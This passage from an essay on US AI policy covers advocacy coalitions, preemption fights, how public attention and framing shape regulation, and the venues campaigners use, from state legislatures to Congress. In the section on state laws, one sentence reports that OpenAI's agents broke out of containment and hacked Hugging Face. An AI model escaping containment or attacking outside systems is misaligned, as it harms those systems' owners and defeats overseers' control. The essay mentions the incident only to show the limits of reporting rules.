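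It is uncertain whether these factions are advocacy coalitions in the full sense. Safety advocates and ethics researchers have been organizing for about a decade or longer, but the movement to accelerate AI, which later merged into the Tech Right, appeared only in late 2022. Party loyalty could also rearrange the factions. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) uses a survey of 129 state legislators and studies of debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to examine how a bipartisan issue might become partisan. If AI becomes a partisan issue nationally, the two populist factions will probably find it harder to work together.

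### Alliances that may split over a bill

The broadest alliance so far has formed against preemption, in which a federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Opponents of the moratorium included Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, and the MAGA activist Steve Bannon. The alliance held together again later that year, when supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defense bill.

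The coalition's members agreed on opposing preemption, but most of the factions seem to value state laws as a means to their own goals. Safety advocates want rules for the labs, ethics advocates want protection from discrimination, and populists want to restrain powerful companies. Because preemption affects the whole of AI policy, a general belief in state authority might count as part of the policy core under the framework. But for most of these factions, opposing preemption is a secondary belief that serves several different policy cores.

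A federal bill that required strict testing of frontier models in exchange for overriding state AI laws would expose those differences. Some safety advocates might accept it because it would achieve their main aim. People who cared most about discrimination or child safety could lose the state laws they relied on and gain little. A hint of this split already appears in safety advocates' objections to Anthropic's leaked bill, which would have overridden some state laws.

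Child-safety groups have already split in this way. Gage reports that they agree technology companies should be accountable but disagree on the remedy. Fairplay and Encode want companies to have a legal duty of care and to check users' ages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology regard age checks as an identity checkpoint for the internet. The Center even signed a letter against age checks with Americans for Prosperity, a conservative organization.

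Shared words can hide such disagreements until a law has to define those words. AI Safety uses "accountability" to mean testing models, while AI Populists use it to mean antitrust cases and subpoenas. Justen finds the same problem with "beat China", which safety advocates use to argue for strict controls on chip exports and the Tech Right uses to argue for selling more chips. Populist conservatives' proposals are sometimes vague, especially on jobs, according to The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, so allies may not know what these conservatives would support.

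The alliance against data centers has a more concrete demand, and local voters backed that demand in almost every ballot measure in November 2026. AI Populists and MAGA Populists can both vote against a particular data center. A national halt would be harder to agree on, because construction unions want the jobs and some AI Populists think AI regulation shouldn't be tied to it.

*Bridging the Gap* (2021) argues that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its long-term dangers can still support the same policy without agreeing on why, an arrangement called an incompletely theorized agreement. It suggests military AI and the protection of public debate as possible subjects. Such an agreement is most likely to work for a narrow measure whose terms both sides can accept, like the limit on building on Tahoe's steep slopes. A comprehensive AI law would have to settle who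 regulates, which harms come first and what happens to state laws, and those questions involve policy core beliefs.

The factions are also in a poor position to negotiate such a law because they have too many other ways to pursue their goals. After losing twice in Congress, the Tech Right turned to the president, who signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. A faction that can get part of what it wants from the White House has less reason to bargain with its opponents in Congress.

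## Changing how an issue is seen and winning attention

A map of factions covers only people who are already in the conflict. To expand the conflict, challengers have to reach people who belong to no faction, most of whom have never thought about the issue. Challengers need to raise the issue's salience so that these people have a reason to get involved, and change its policy image so that they have a reason to take the challengers' side.

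Changing how an issue is seen and winning attention can each fail without the other. In the earlier example of twelve insiders, the challengers trailed by six votes. If a better image of the issue wins them 70% of the newcomers but only ten people join, they gain a net four votes and still lose. Publicity without a better image also fails, because newcomers who split evenly leave the gap at six.

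Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026), in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, make the same point about elections. If voters change their minds about an issue but still think it unimportant, politicians may see no reason to antagonize an interest group over it. But attention can work without persuasion when enough people already agree. Several studies they cite attribute the rise of far-right voting in Europe to the growing salience of immigration, with little change in what people thought about it. Attention helped the opponents of immigration because they tend to care about the issue more than its supporters do.

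### Why business prefers quiet

Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business does best when few voters pay attention. He studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers cared intensely about these rules, but almost nobody else did. Managers' expertise won deference from legislators, journalists relied on managers for explanations, and much of the real bargaining took place in informal working groups. Voters were angry about executive pay, however, so politicians who expected to answer for the result gave less weight to managers' expertise.

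Political scientists call regulation of this kind a hard issue, meaning that it is technical and the parties have not taught their supporters what to think about it. In a 2020 survey of six rich countries, at least 40% of respondents in each country said they understood the important issues in finance only slightly well or not at all. This keeps most people out of the debate, but it also means many have no firm opinion to overcome.

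Culpepper argues persuasively that business usually has the advantage when an issue gets little public attention, but business can also win when attention is high. The tobacco industry kept its influence over state policy despite years of loud opposition. An industry's weakness can also be a cause of public attacks, since an industry that has already lost its allies is easier to attack.

### How attention arrives and leaves

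Issues often gain attention through a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997), defined this as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests that worse harm is possible. The harm must fall mainly on one place or community. Officials and the public must also learn of the event at the same time, which gives insiders no chance to prepare an explanation first.

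Culpepper and his coauthors think this definition leaves out too much. The 2008 crisis focused attention on finance, even though Goldman Sachs knew that markets were falling before the public did. They would include corporate scandals, in which journalists reveal that a company has broken a law or a shared norm. Culpepper, Jung and Lee (2024), in *Banklash*, cite the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. In 2002 Congress quickly passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on corporate governance, which the Republican majority in the House had opposed weeks earlier.

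An event has little effect on policy until someone explains what it means. Birkland found that what happened after an event depended heavily on who was already organized. Environmental groups could respond to an oil spill with an explanation and a list of demands, while there was usually no comparable lobby for natural disasters. Congressional hearings can also supply the explanation. Culpepper and Lee, in *The Art of the Shitty Deal*, argue that hearings about Goldman Sachs gave journalists a clear story before Congress passed its 2010 financial reform.

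The economist Anthony Downs described how attention leaves. In a 1972 essay on the environment he set out an issue-attention cycle with five stages:

1. A problem exists, and may be at its worst, but only specialists care.
2. An event alarms the public, and people are confident that the problem can be solved quickly.
3. They learn what a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements causing the problem.
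4. They become discouraged or bored, and another issue enters its second stage.
5. Attention settles at a low level, though usually higher than before, and the agencies and programs created in the meantime keep working.

Downs thought the cycle applied to problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many others, and are not exciting enough to hold the public's attention. He expected concern about pollution to fade more slowly than most, because nearly everyone could see it and it had obvious villains. His essay argues from examples and gives no way to predict how long any stage will last. It suggests that challengers should have a proposal ready before the second stage, since they may have little time to write one afterwards.

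### What news coverage changes

Researchers can rarely tell whether news coverage creates public interest or follows it, because outlets publish what they think their readers want. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, avoided this problem by persuading journalists to publish at randomly chosen times. Negotiations took nearly five years and involved 48 mostly small American outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiment.

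In each of 35 runs between October 2014 and March 2016, two to five outlets agreed to write about one subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to have similar news and chose one at random for publication. They then counted Twitter posts about the whole policy area in both weeks.

Posts rose by 19.4% on the first day, and the effect had disappeared by about the sixth. Over the week, people wrote 13,166 extra posts. The researchers' headline figure of 62.7% compares these with the posts on one average day, but compared with the whole week's posts, the increase was 10.4%. That is still a lot for about three articles, and it was similar among Republicans and Democrats. By comparison, a new episode of the television drama *Scandal* produced about a hundred times as much discussion.

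The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points toward the articles' position. People who already agreed may have spoken up, so the shift doesn't show that anyone was persuaded. The researchers tended to use quiet news weeks, and the same articles might have had less effect in a busy one.

Anand, King and colleagues (2025) later tested persuasion directly in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, working with Focus Online, a large German news site, and about 15,200 of its readers. They showed some readers a true item and others a false version of it, and corrected the false ones immediately afterwards. Of the readers who saw a true report that crime had fallen, 68.5% then gave the right answer about crime, compared with 35.2% of those who saw a false report that it had risen. Effects on political attitudes and policy preferences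 were close to zero on all four topics. But the items were only a few sentences long, and the policy questions were loosely connected to them. After the item about crime rates, for example, the researchers asked about facial recognition in public places.

Scandals seem to persuade people more, probably because they have a culprit and a fairly obvious remedy. For *Banklash*, the researchers surveyed 27,673 people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States in early 2020, then invited them back for experiments. Some read an article based on real coverage of a scandal at a large bank in their country, and a control group read about an ordinary company such as Office Depot. Everyone then answered six questions about regulating banks, which the researchers combined into a scale from 1 to 5.

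The scandal articles raised support for stricter rules by 0.10 to 0.13 points, or 13% to 17% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers varied). It made no significant difference whether the article quoted politicians, described a victim or said that banks had captured their regulators. A flattering article about the bank's chief executive had no significant effect.

These effects are small and somewhat unstable. In the first experiment, they were statistically clear in four countries but not in Switzerland or Britain. When Culpepper and colleagues repeated the test months later with different scandals, the average effect was 0.06 and was clear only in Australia, France and Britain. The Swiss trusted big banks more than respondents elsewhere, so there may have been less hostility for a scandal to bring out.

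In their 2026 study of Facebook, Culpepper and colleagues had 3,986 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States read either a neutral business article or one about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained private data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. On five-point scales, the scandal article raised support for regulating technology companies by between 0.10 points in Britain and 0.32 in the United States. It raised how important people considered the issue personally by an average of 0.44 points. People on the left and right responded about equally.

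Among people who read the article, strong support for regulation rose from 36% before the experiment to 50% after it for centrists and conservatives, and from 53% to 63% for progressives. The researchers describe this as majority support across the political spectrum, although 50% is not quite a majority. These figures also compare the same readers before and after, without subtracting any change in the control group.

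Anger appears to be the main way the article changed opinions. It made readers much angrier, and opinions shifted more than twice as much among those who had not already been angry at technology companies as among those who had. That would help challengers who want to draw new people into a conflict, although readers who were already angry also had less room to move up the scale. Readers said they were more likely to sign petitions, contact representatives or protest, but the increase was statistically clear only in Germany and the United States, and nobody checked whether they actually did so.

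### The gap between opinion and policy

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues tracked what happened to policy itself on the 98 federal issues about which they had interviewed 315 advocates and officials. They chose the issues by asking a random sample of lobbyists what each had worked on most recently, so the list included many obscure disputes as well as famous ones.

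About 60% of the 98 issues saw no policy change over roughly four years of observation. When policy did change, the change was usually large. Reframing was much rarer than policy change, and the researchers judged that only about four issues had been even partly reframed. Lobbyists tried to change how others saw their issues, but their opponents knew the facts equally well and contradicted them. Officials who had worked on a subject for years were also hard to surprise.

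The sample could not include complaints that no lobbyist had taken up, and the mobilization of bias would have most of its effect on those. The status quo may therefore be even safer than the figures suggest. On the other hand, four years is a short time for a policy image to change, since the image of nuclear power took longer.

| Study | What it measured | Main result | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
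| King and colleagues | Public talk | 10.4% more Twitter posts | About a week |
| Culpepper and colleagues, on banks | Opinion | Support for regulation up 0.10 to 0.13 points out of 5 | Right after reading |
| Culpepper and colleagues, on Facebook | Opinion, salience and intentions | Personal importance up 0.44 points out of 5 | Right after reading |
| Baumgartner and four colleagues | Federal policy | No change on about 60% of issues | About four years |

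These results are compatible because the studies address different questions. The trial of news coverage measures how much the public talks, the survey experiments measure how an article affects people who read it, and the study of 98 issues shows how seldom anything disturbs a policy in an ordinary year. None of the studies varied attention at random and then followed its effects through to a law, so there is evidence for each step but not for the whole sequence.

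Much of an article's effect could be lost at each step between publication and a change in policy. Every participant in the survey experiments was given an article to read, which rarely happens outside such experiments. If an article raises strong support by 14 percentage points among its readers, but only 5% of the public reads it, strong support nationally rises by 0.7 points. Most of those readers will do nothing about the issue, and some live in districts whose representatives already agree with them.

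*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about five million Twitter posts from the public with posts about AI from members of Congress between 2017 and early 2021, testing statistically whether changes in one series came before changes in the other. Public discussion tended to precede Congress's attention to AI, but only when it was about the economic side of AI and not its ethics. Something else could have influenced first the public and then Congress, and the study measured politicians' posts rather than legislation. Still, the result suggests that how an issue is framed affects whether politicians respond to the public.

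### Which messages about AI move people

Many people say they worry about AI when pollsters ask, but in 2025 few ranked it among the most important problems. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. About 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, but respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems.

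The same paper reports an October 2025 test of 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose which would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition. Overall, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction, came last.

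Forcing people to choose prevents them from rating everything highly, and it shows how far apart the messages are as well as their order. But the scores are relative, so the top message might persuade hardly anyone, and the bottom one might still persuade some people. Each theme also had only three messages, so one odd line about an AI therapist lowered the whole mental health score. In focus groups, people who cared a great deal about jobs rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The researchers work for organizations that run or advise campaigns, so they have a stake in the answer, although their finding is unwelcome to many people who share their worry about extinction.

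Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result with three ideas from psychology: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage more with things they can relate to themselves. All three are plausible, but the researchers concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI.

Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal from a British organization that studies social movements, set out plans for message experiments in the United States and Britain. Its British trial, in March 2026, had 3,467 adult participants, random assignment and an analysis plan registered in advance. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. On an index with a top score of 100, the results included:

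| Harm | Score |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The scores compare harms with one another, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, which is better evidence than a stated intention. However, it is unclear from that total which harm led people to sign, and signing a petition during a survey takes little effort.

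In both studies, extinction was a poor message for mobilizing the general public. Jobs won easily in America but came well behind the environment in Britain. The American study didn't test an environmental message, so the winner partly depends on which messages researchers include. But the British result fits the success of local campaigns against data centers, where people can name the site, the water supply and the official who will decide. Both studies predate the government's restrictions on Mythos and GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, and the ranking may have changed since.

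A message that fails with the public can work on other audiences. ControlAI, a small British campaign group, has persuaded more than a hundred members of the UK Parliament to back its warnings about extinction. In experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that stories about extinction raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms.

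### When the frame and the policy come apart

People judge a proposed remedy by whether it fixes the problem as it was framed to them. Suppose a group wants independent testing of frontier models for catastrophic risks, but campaigns on stories about chatbots and suicidal teenagers because parents respond to them. If it wins, the most natural result is a law about teenagers and chatbots, perhaps with age checks and parental controls, which would do nothing about an AI model used for cyberattacks.

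Trippenbach and colleagues believe the gap can be bridged. In their account, pressure over many separate harms adds up to "policy demand", and lawmakers respond with general measures such as pre-release testing, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection. They compare this to how worries about air quality, wildlife and energy came together as environmental policy. They admit that the process could stall at symbolic measures or provoke the industry into dismissing the whole subject as a moral panic.

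How much a child safety law helps the broader campaign depends on its remedy. An agency that can demand a model before release could begin by testing for child safety and later test for hacking under the same legal power, but an age limit creates no such power. Campaigners who want the broader policy therefore have to get the general power into the first bill, even though their newest allies may see it as a distraction and opponents will call it overreach.

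The mismatch is worse for the harm that mobilized people most in the British trial. A resident who joins a campaign over water and electricity can get everything they want if the developer builds the data center elsewhere, and may then stop campaigning. Campaigners who had counted on that resident for a fight over model testing would also risk losing their trust, since an ally who discovers that their grievance was mainly a means to something else has reason to feel used.

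### How opponents keep an issue quiet

People who benefit when an issue gets little public attention can keep it that way without winning a public argument, for example by keeping the subject technical. A dispute over who should bear a bank's losses attracts more people than a dispute over capital ratios, though the two can be the same dispute. Technical language is often necessary because a rule has to define its terms. Plain language also has drawbacks. Plenty of people can agree with a statement in the *Banklash* survey that bankers who take excessive risks "should face jail time" without having a view on any actual bill.

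When companies announce that they are dealing with a problem themselves, a new law seems less urgent to the public. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this for environmental rules in a 2019 study and found that voluntary programs by companies could reduce support for government regulation among activists and officials as well as the public. But self-regulation can come too late to prevent a law. After lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, the chatbot company Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar minors from open-ended conversations. California had already passed a law on companion chatbots earlier that month.

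Delay helps defenders of the status quo because public interest fades over Downs's cycle. If interest halved every month, to use an invented rate, less than 2% of it would remain after six months. Since these defenders want no change, a postponed decision is usually as good for them as a favorable one. They may also have a good case for waiting. The legal scholar Roberta Romano, whose work is cited in *Banklash*, argues that Congress tends to pass financial laws too quickly after scandals and with too little information. An honest delay is easier to recognize if officials set a deadline and list the facts they are waiting for.

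Appointing a commission can serve the same purpose, since politicians can say they have acted while putting off the decision. But a commission with strong powers can also produce a steady supply of news. Culpepper and Lee, in *Media Frames, Partisan Identification and the Australian Banking Scandal*, describe how a series of scandals led Australia's government to appoint a Royal Commission on the banks in 2017. The government had resisted for more than a year and gave in on the day the four largest banks asked for an inquiry to end the uncertainty. The commission could compel witnesses and held public hearings. In 2018 Australians learned that financial advisers had kept charging dead customers fees, and the chief executive and chair of AMP, one of the country's largest financial companies, both resigned.

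## Choosing where to press the case: the venues for AI policy

The Australian inquiry hurt the banks because it had the legal power to make their executives testify. A campaign that has won attention needs an institution with comparable power that can act before people lose interest. In American AI policy, the main options are state legislatures, attorneys general, courts, federal agencies and Congress. Political scientists call the search for the most favorable institution "venue shopping", and every side in a conflict can do it.

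### Seven things to compare

A campaign needs a venue with the legal authority to grant what it wants. A city council might agree that labs should report accidents, but the frontier AI laws of California and Illinois both stop local governments from regulating the subject, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A campaign also needs standing, the right to bring a matter before the venue. Anyone can write to a legislator, but a federal court hears only plaintiffs with a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy, so fear of a future catastrophe is usually not enough.

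Who can use a venue depends on how much it costs, how long it takes and what expertise it requires. A joint letter from state officials takes some staff time and perhaps a few weeks, while a product liability suit can take years and require several expert witnesses. Judges and state legislators may also need long explanations of how a model works, which helps whichever side employs more engineers.

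Campaigners can easily overlook how far a win spreads and how easily opponents can reverse it. Suppose a group gives a federal bill a 10% chance of passing and a state bill a 50% chance. If the federal law would affect all the conduct the group cares about, the state bill is the better bet as long as it would affect more than a fifth of that conduct, since 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If Congress or a court also has an even chance of overturning the state law, the break-even point rises to two-fifths. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to real bills, so a state with a small share of the country's population can still be a good venue if its law would affect enough of the conduct. California's rules can affect most of what the leading labs do because several of them have their headquarters there.

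### Why groups choose the venues they do

Groups rarely make this calculation so deliberately. Pralle (2003), in *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, studied how Canadian environmental groups took their campaign against logging abroad. The best-known fight was over Clayoquot Sound, an area of old-growth rainforest on the coast of British Columbia. The provincial government owned most of British Columbia's forests and earned money from logging them. In 1993 the police arrested more than 800 people who had blocked a logging road in the area. Campaigners also asked European and American companies to stop buying the province's wood and paper. These companies were not venues in the strict sense, because they had no authority over Canadian forests, but they could cancel their contracts.

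The study supports Baumgartner and Jones's view of venue shopping but finds the practice more experimental and less calculated than most earlier research suggested. Groups also chose venues that suited their own needs and identities, and they changed their minds as they learned. For example, an organization staffed by lawyers is likely to sue, and one whose members joined to protest may lose them if it spends their money on lobbyists. Such habits can be sensible, because a group that loses its supporters cannot press its case anywhere. One campaign is not enough evidence to tell how often habit outweighs calculation, but a group can ask whether it chose a venue on its merits or because it already knew how to work there.

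*The "Mouse That Roared"* (Pralle 2006), a study of Canadian towns that restricted lawn pesticides, found that venue shopping can also backfire. Hudson, Quebec, passed such a by-law in 1991, and two lawn-care companies challenged it in court. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the by-law in 2001, so the companies' challenge led to a national precedent for the kind of rule they opposed.

The American industry did better. After the US Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that federal law left room for local pesticide rules, the industry lobbied state legislatures, and most states ended up forbidding such local rules. Pralle's comparison of the two countries, *Timing and Sequence in Agenda Setting and Policy Change*, attributes much of the difference to which side had mobilized more at the start and to venue shifts at key moments.

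### State legislatures

State legislatures have produced most of the binding rules on frontier AI in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, recalls that eight of the state's members of Congress had taken the unusual step of intervening against it. Legislators in other states learned from the controversy, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that later state bills shifted from liability toward transparency.

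Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, followed it with a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The bill lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Large developers of frontier models must publish a report with each new model and a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill set no particular standard and only required developers to explain whether and how they managed the risks. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in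 imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

The law's limits became clear in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, but state officials said the incident fell below the reporting threshold.

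New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she signed the amended version in March 2026 and that it closely follows California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It also creates an oversight office that large developers must fund. Illinois became the third state with such a law in the summer of 2026 and also required independent audits.

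Colorado's 2024 AI Act aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that influence important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan, so it affected many ordinary businesses as well as developers. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. The law firm Alston & Bird says the litigation led Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to agree not to enforce the act until the state had written detailed rules or amended it. A magistrate judge also blocked enforcement on April 27, but no court decided whether the act was constitutional.

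In May the legislature replaced the act with a narrower law based on notices to consumers. The suit was not the only reason, since McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* notes that the new law reflects the recommendations of a group the governor had convened the previous fall. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's suit delays it.

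### Attorneys general and private lawsuits

State attorneys general can often act without a new law, because every state already forbids deceptive business practices. Their easiest tool is a joint letter. Forty of them opposed the 2025 proposal for a moratorium on state AI laws, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 asked Congress to set up a comprehensive regulatory framework immediately, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. Congress has not done so. Letters to companies can be more effective, because the signers can then sue. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that its chatbots had harmed children.

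Private plaintiffs went to court earlier. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son had become attached to one of its chatbots and died by suicide. Like earlier plaintiffs against social media firms, she argued that the product was defective. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families.

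The settlement ended the case without a trial, so it left no binding precedent on whether a chatbot's words are speech or part of a product. But the suits probably contributed to Character.AI's nationwide ban on open-ended conversations with minors, which no court had ordered. Bad publicity and California's new chatbot law may also have played a part.

Liability lawsuits are well suited to this kind of harm because it has an identifiable victim. They are much less useful against a catastrophe that has not happened.

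### Federal agencies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive products nationwide. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots. But in July 2026 it proposed a policy statement that could weaken state rules. President Trump had asked the agency, in a December 2025 order, to explain when a state law that makes developers alter truthful outputs conflicts with the federal ban on deception. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, found that the proposal singled out Colorado's AI Act, which the state had already repealed. The statement was still a proposal in late November.

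The Commerce Department's export powers are the fastest tool any American official has used on a frontier lab. They kept Anthropic's two best models off the market for 19 days in June 2026 but produced no lasting rule. Outsiders also have very little access to this process. They cannot start a case themselves, though a company that officials trust may be able to prompt one, as Amazon apparently did.

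The Justice Department now has two AI task forces. The December 2025 order created one to sue states over their AI laws. The other, formed in November 2026, coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). A campaigner who wants the department to act against an AI company would need the second task force, and would have to persuade the same attorney general who oversees the first.

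### Three bills in Congress

A federal statute would have the widest reach and be among the hardest wins to reverse, but Congress is slow. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate bills ranged from an AI "kill switch" to a ban on superintelligence, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of them.

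Three more ambitious proposals were on the table by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how they would do it:

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main distinguishing feature | Status |
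|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards | Rewritten in November by Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | A developer would need approval before releasing a model | Introduced by Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican |

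Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill but point out that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If the president signed it in mid-2027, those measures would begin around the end of 2028, but the government's emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, which gives these bills a better chance of a hearing and a floor vote. The bills will still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and the president can veto them. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think the new Congress could produce a federal standard but do not expect the midterms to end the patchwork of state laws.

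### Preemption as a change of venue

Federal preemption would let companies and officials who dislike state AI laws defeat them with one win in Washington instead of fighting each law in its state capital. The American pesticide industry followed the same logic when it moved its efforts from towns to state legislatures, as did Illinois and California when they took authority over frontier AI away from their cities.

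The case for federal preemption is reasonable. AI models cross state lines, and a developer that had to satisfy many conflicting laws might spend its money on lawyers instead of safety. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the December 2025 order's warning about "50 discordant State" standards. But the state laws on frontier AI are not very discordant. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes their definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical. The complaint is stronger against laws like Colorado's original act, which covered many more companies and which few other states copied closely.

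Supporters of preemption have tried one venue after another:

| Date | Attempt | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive order attacking state AI laws through lawsuits and funding | In force |
| March 2026 | White House framework asking Congress for a single national standard | Congress has not enacted it |
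| April 2026 | Justice Department support for xAI's suit against Colorado | Colorado replaced its law before a ruling |
| June 2026 | Bipartisan House draft that would override some state laws for three years | Trahan rewrote the bill to protect stronger state laws |
| July 2026 | FTC statement on conflicts with state law | Still a proposal |

The president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Federal law overrides state law through the Constitution, statutes, treaties and regulations that Congress has authorized, so the order had to work indirectly. Besides creating the task force to sue states, it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that the main preemption attempts of the past year came through executive action rather than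 a statute. EPIC has argued at each step that the administration lacks the power to preempt state laws this way.

EPIC's legal argument looks sound, but Colorado gave up much of its law while the case was still pending, which shows that pressure can work without a legal victory. The case also didn't depend on preemption, since xAI relied mainly on the First Amendment and the Justice Department on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Equal protection has little to do with a law about reporting accidents, so the department would need a different argument against SB 53. The First Amendment could still threaten SB 53, because disclosure laws compel companies to speak.

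The effect of a federal law on state law depends on whether it sets a ceiling or a floor. If Congress gave developers seven days to report a serious incident, a ceiling would impose that deadline in every state. A floor would also replace California's 15-day deadline, but it would let New York keep its stricter limit of 72 hours.

Comparing whole laws is harder than comparing deadlines. California's law protects whistleblowers and New York's does not, but New York's is stricter in some other respect. Someone would have to decide whether to compare the laws clause by clause or as a whole, and the choice could determine how much state law survived.

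The position in Congress changed quickly in 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered the June draft from Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The version they introduced, the original FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

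In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, ranging from Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, urged the Senate to set strong federal minimum standards and let states go further. Trahan's November 19 revision set federal minimums, and by December none of the three main proposals would preempt stronger state laws. The letter may have helped, but the revision also came 16 days after an election that gave Democrats the House, and Obernolte had not formally joined it. A bill that needs Republican votes could easily be changed to preempt stronger state laws again.

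### Companies shop for venues too

Three of the leading AI companies have favored different venues. xAI has sued both Colorado and Minnesota in federal court. Minnesota had banned AI tools that make fake nude images of people, and Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the Justice Department filed a statement in August supporting the company. Litigation makes sense for a company that objects to particular laws and has an administration willing to help.

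OpenAI has backed similar laws in California, New York and Illinois as the basis of a de facto national standard. The company calls this "reverse federalism", according to MultiState. This approach gives OpenAI much of the uniformity that preemption would bring, without waiting for Congress. It also gives the company a reason to support new state bills that copy the earlier laws and to oppose bills that go much further.

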